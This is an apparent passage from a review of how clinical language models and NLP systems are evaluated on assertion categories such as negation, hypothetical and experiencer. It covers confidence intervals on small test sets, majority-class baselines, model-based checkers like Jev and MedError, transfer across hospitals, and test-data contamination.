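Suppose a second model gets 13 of the 20 right, or 65%. Its interval runs from 43% to 82%. The 20-point lead could be due to chance. If both models had a true success rate of 55%, their scores would still differ by at least four questions about a quarter of the time. If the first model had answered 90 of 200 questions correctly, its interval would narrow to 38–52%.

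Finding enough cases of a rare class takes a lot of labelling. Conditional problems made up 0.9% of mentions in the 2010 i2b2/VA test, and at that rate annotators would have to label about 22,000 mentions to find 200. Researchers could combine datasets, but the definitions may not match. The conditional class makes up 5–6% of mentions in *SemEval-2015 Task 14* (Elhadad, Pradhan and colleagues, 2015), partly because it includes warnings such as "Pt should come back if any rash occurs", which the 2010 task counts as hypothetical.

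The self-harm study gives real examples of wide intervals. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model from 2025, had an F1 of 0.51 on historical self-harm, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.68. RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, had an F1 of 0.18, with an interval of 0 to 0.43. Gemma was probably better on this class, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. When Kormilitzin and colleagues simplified the task to separating recent self-harm from everything else, RoBERTa scored higher on the recent cases, with 0.81 to Gemma's 0.74.

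A system can also score high accuracy on a rare category without recognizing any cases of it. *Task 2* (Mowery, Velupillai and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which systems had to identify who had each condition in 133 discharge summaries. Four of the 14 entries had an accuracy of exactly 98.4%. Elhadad and colleagues reused the summaries a year later and report that 98.4% of the conditions belonged to the patient, so those four entries probably answered "patient" every time. Another entry reached 99.3%, but only 6% of the experiencer cues it marked in the text matched the reference cues.

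### Using models to check models

Automatic checkers could make larger tests practical, but they also make errors. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of written answers. Given a statement and a radiology report, it estimates whether the report supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

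Jev gave the expected answer in 125 of 131 constructed cases (95.4%). After looking at its errors, the researchers corrected three reference labels and simplified one statement, which raised the score to 129 (98.5%). The changes seem reasonable, but the first score is safer to rely on because the model's errors prompted them.

One of the two remaining failures involved a double negative. The statement was "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion", and the report described a left effusion (fluid around the lung). Jev judged that the report contradicted the statement. In the other failure, Jev judged that "No acute osseous abnormality" in a chest report contradicted a claim about a broken thigh bone, but a chest X-ray doesn't show the thigh bone.

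In the revised set, Jev got all 22 direct negations right. By the same Wilson formula, that score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 85%. Jev also caught 91.9% of 1,398 false negations in a larger set of altered sentences.

Jev was much less useful for explaining errors. When the researchers moved a finding to the wrong location, Jev assigned an average of 47% of the category weight to "false finding" and only 34% to "wrong location". For changes in severity, the split was 49% to 30%. Huang and colleagues advise against treating these scores as reliable explanations. A checker like this could help count errors, but people would still need to sort them by category.

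*MedError* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how well general language models sort errors. People sorted 1,187 mistakes that four older extraction systems had made on notes from new hospitals into 25 classes. Six language models then tried to do the same, choosing from either 26 or 15 classes.

| Model | F1, 26 classes | F1, 15 classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.505 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.379 | 0.498 |
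| o1 | 0.378 | 0.531 |
| o3-mini | 0.338 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.118 | 0.205 |

GPT-4o did best in most classes, including negation. OpenAI's o1 was strong on implied information and on text that instructs or educates patients, while the largest Llama model did best on errors involving note sections. All the models did poorly on errors involving future events, typing mistakes, syntax and the annotation guidelines. People also found the errors hard to classify, and their agreement was 0.60 in the first round and 0.68 in the second.

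Liu and colleagues removed "annotation error" from the list of classes because they wanted to study machine mistakes. A model using their list therefore can't classify a reference label as wrong, although wrong labels were a common explanation in the Dutch and multiple sclerosis studies.

A checker's instructions can also decide some cases in advance. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a model compares notes with the consultation but must always accept the phrase "Not documented". If a patient mentioned a penicillin allergy and the note said "Allergies: not documented", the model would not flag an error. An error total can also be misleading even when it matches the human count, as happened with CliniCIRCA's automatic judge.

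### Other hospitals, note types and languages

Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which F1 dropped by 4% to 72% when a system moved to a new hospital. That range is too wide for a hospital to predict its own result from another hospital's.

Even within one collection, the type of note can matter more than the choice of system. In the Dutch study, the rule-based program had an F1 of 0.932 on radiology reports but 0.732 on GPs' entries, the least structured notes. RobBERT's F1 fell only from 0.961 to 0.931. A comparison on radiology reports alone would have made the two programs look almost equal.

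The multiple sclerosis notes came from one US hospital and each had at least 600 words, so GPT-5.2's results may not apply to short notes. Label schemes may also differ between languages. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) uses 109 labels, many of which combine status with experiencer, such as a suspected finding in the patient or in someone else. Scores for these labels have no direct equivalent in the six i2b2/VA classes.

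### Public test data and older models

A language model's training data may include a public test, and its score on that test would then partly reflect memorization. Access rules make this less likely for clinical notes. PhysioNet limits the SemEval-2015 data it distributes to approved users, and teams in the 2014 contest had to complete a research ethics course and sign a data use agreement. But papers that are easy to find online reprint sentences from such datasets, often the clearest example of each class.

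There is no direct evidence that exposure raised any of the scores discussed here. Exposure could explain a drop on private notes, like the one Ji and colleagues found, but so could the notes coming from a new hospital. The best protection is to test on new notes that have never been public, with enough cases in each class.

No published test appears to give scores by assertion category for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 or other models released since mid-2026. The Jev study tested GPT-5.6 Luna, but only in a demonstration with three findings, which the model classified correctly in all five runs. The results for negation, family history and time come mainly from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and older models. For uncertainty, the newest models tested are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

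Newer models may well do better, though they don't always. In the multiple sclerosis study, GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the much smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B. But in MedError, o1 and o3-mini scored lower than the older GPT-4o. A stronger model might stop reading "No ataxia" as ataxia, but it would still lose points for the 45 probably correct answers unless someone fixed the reference labels.
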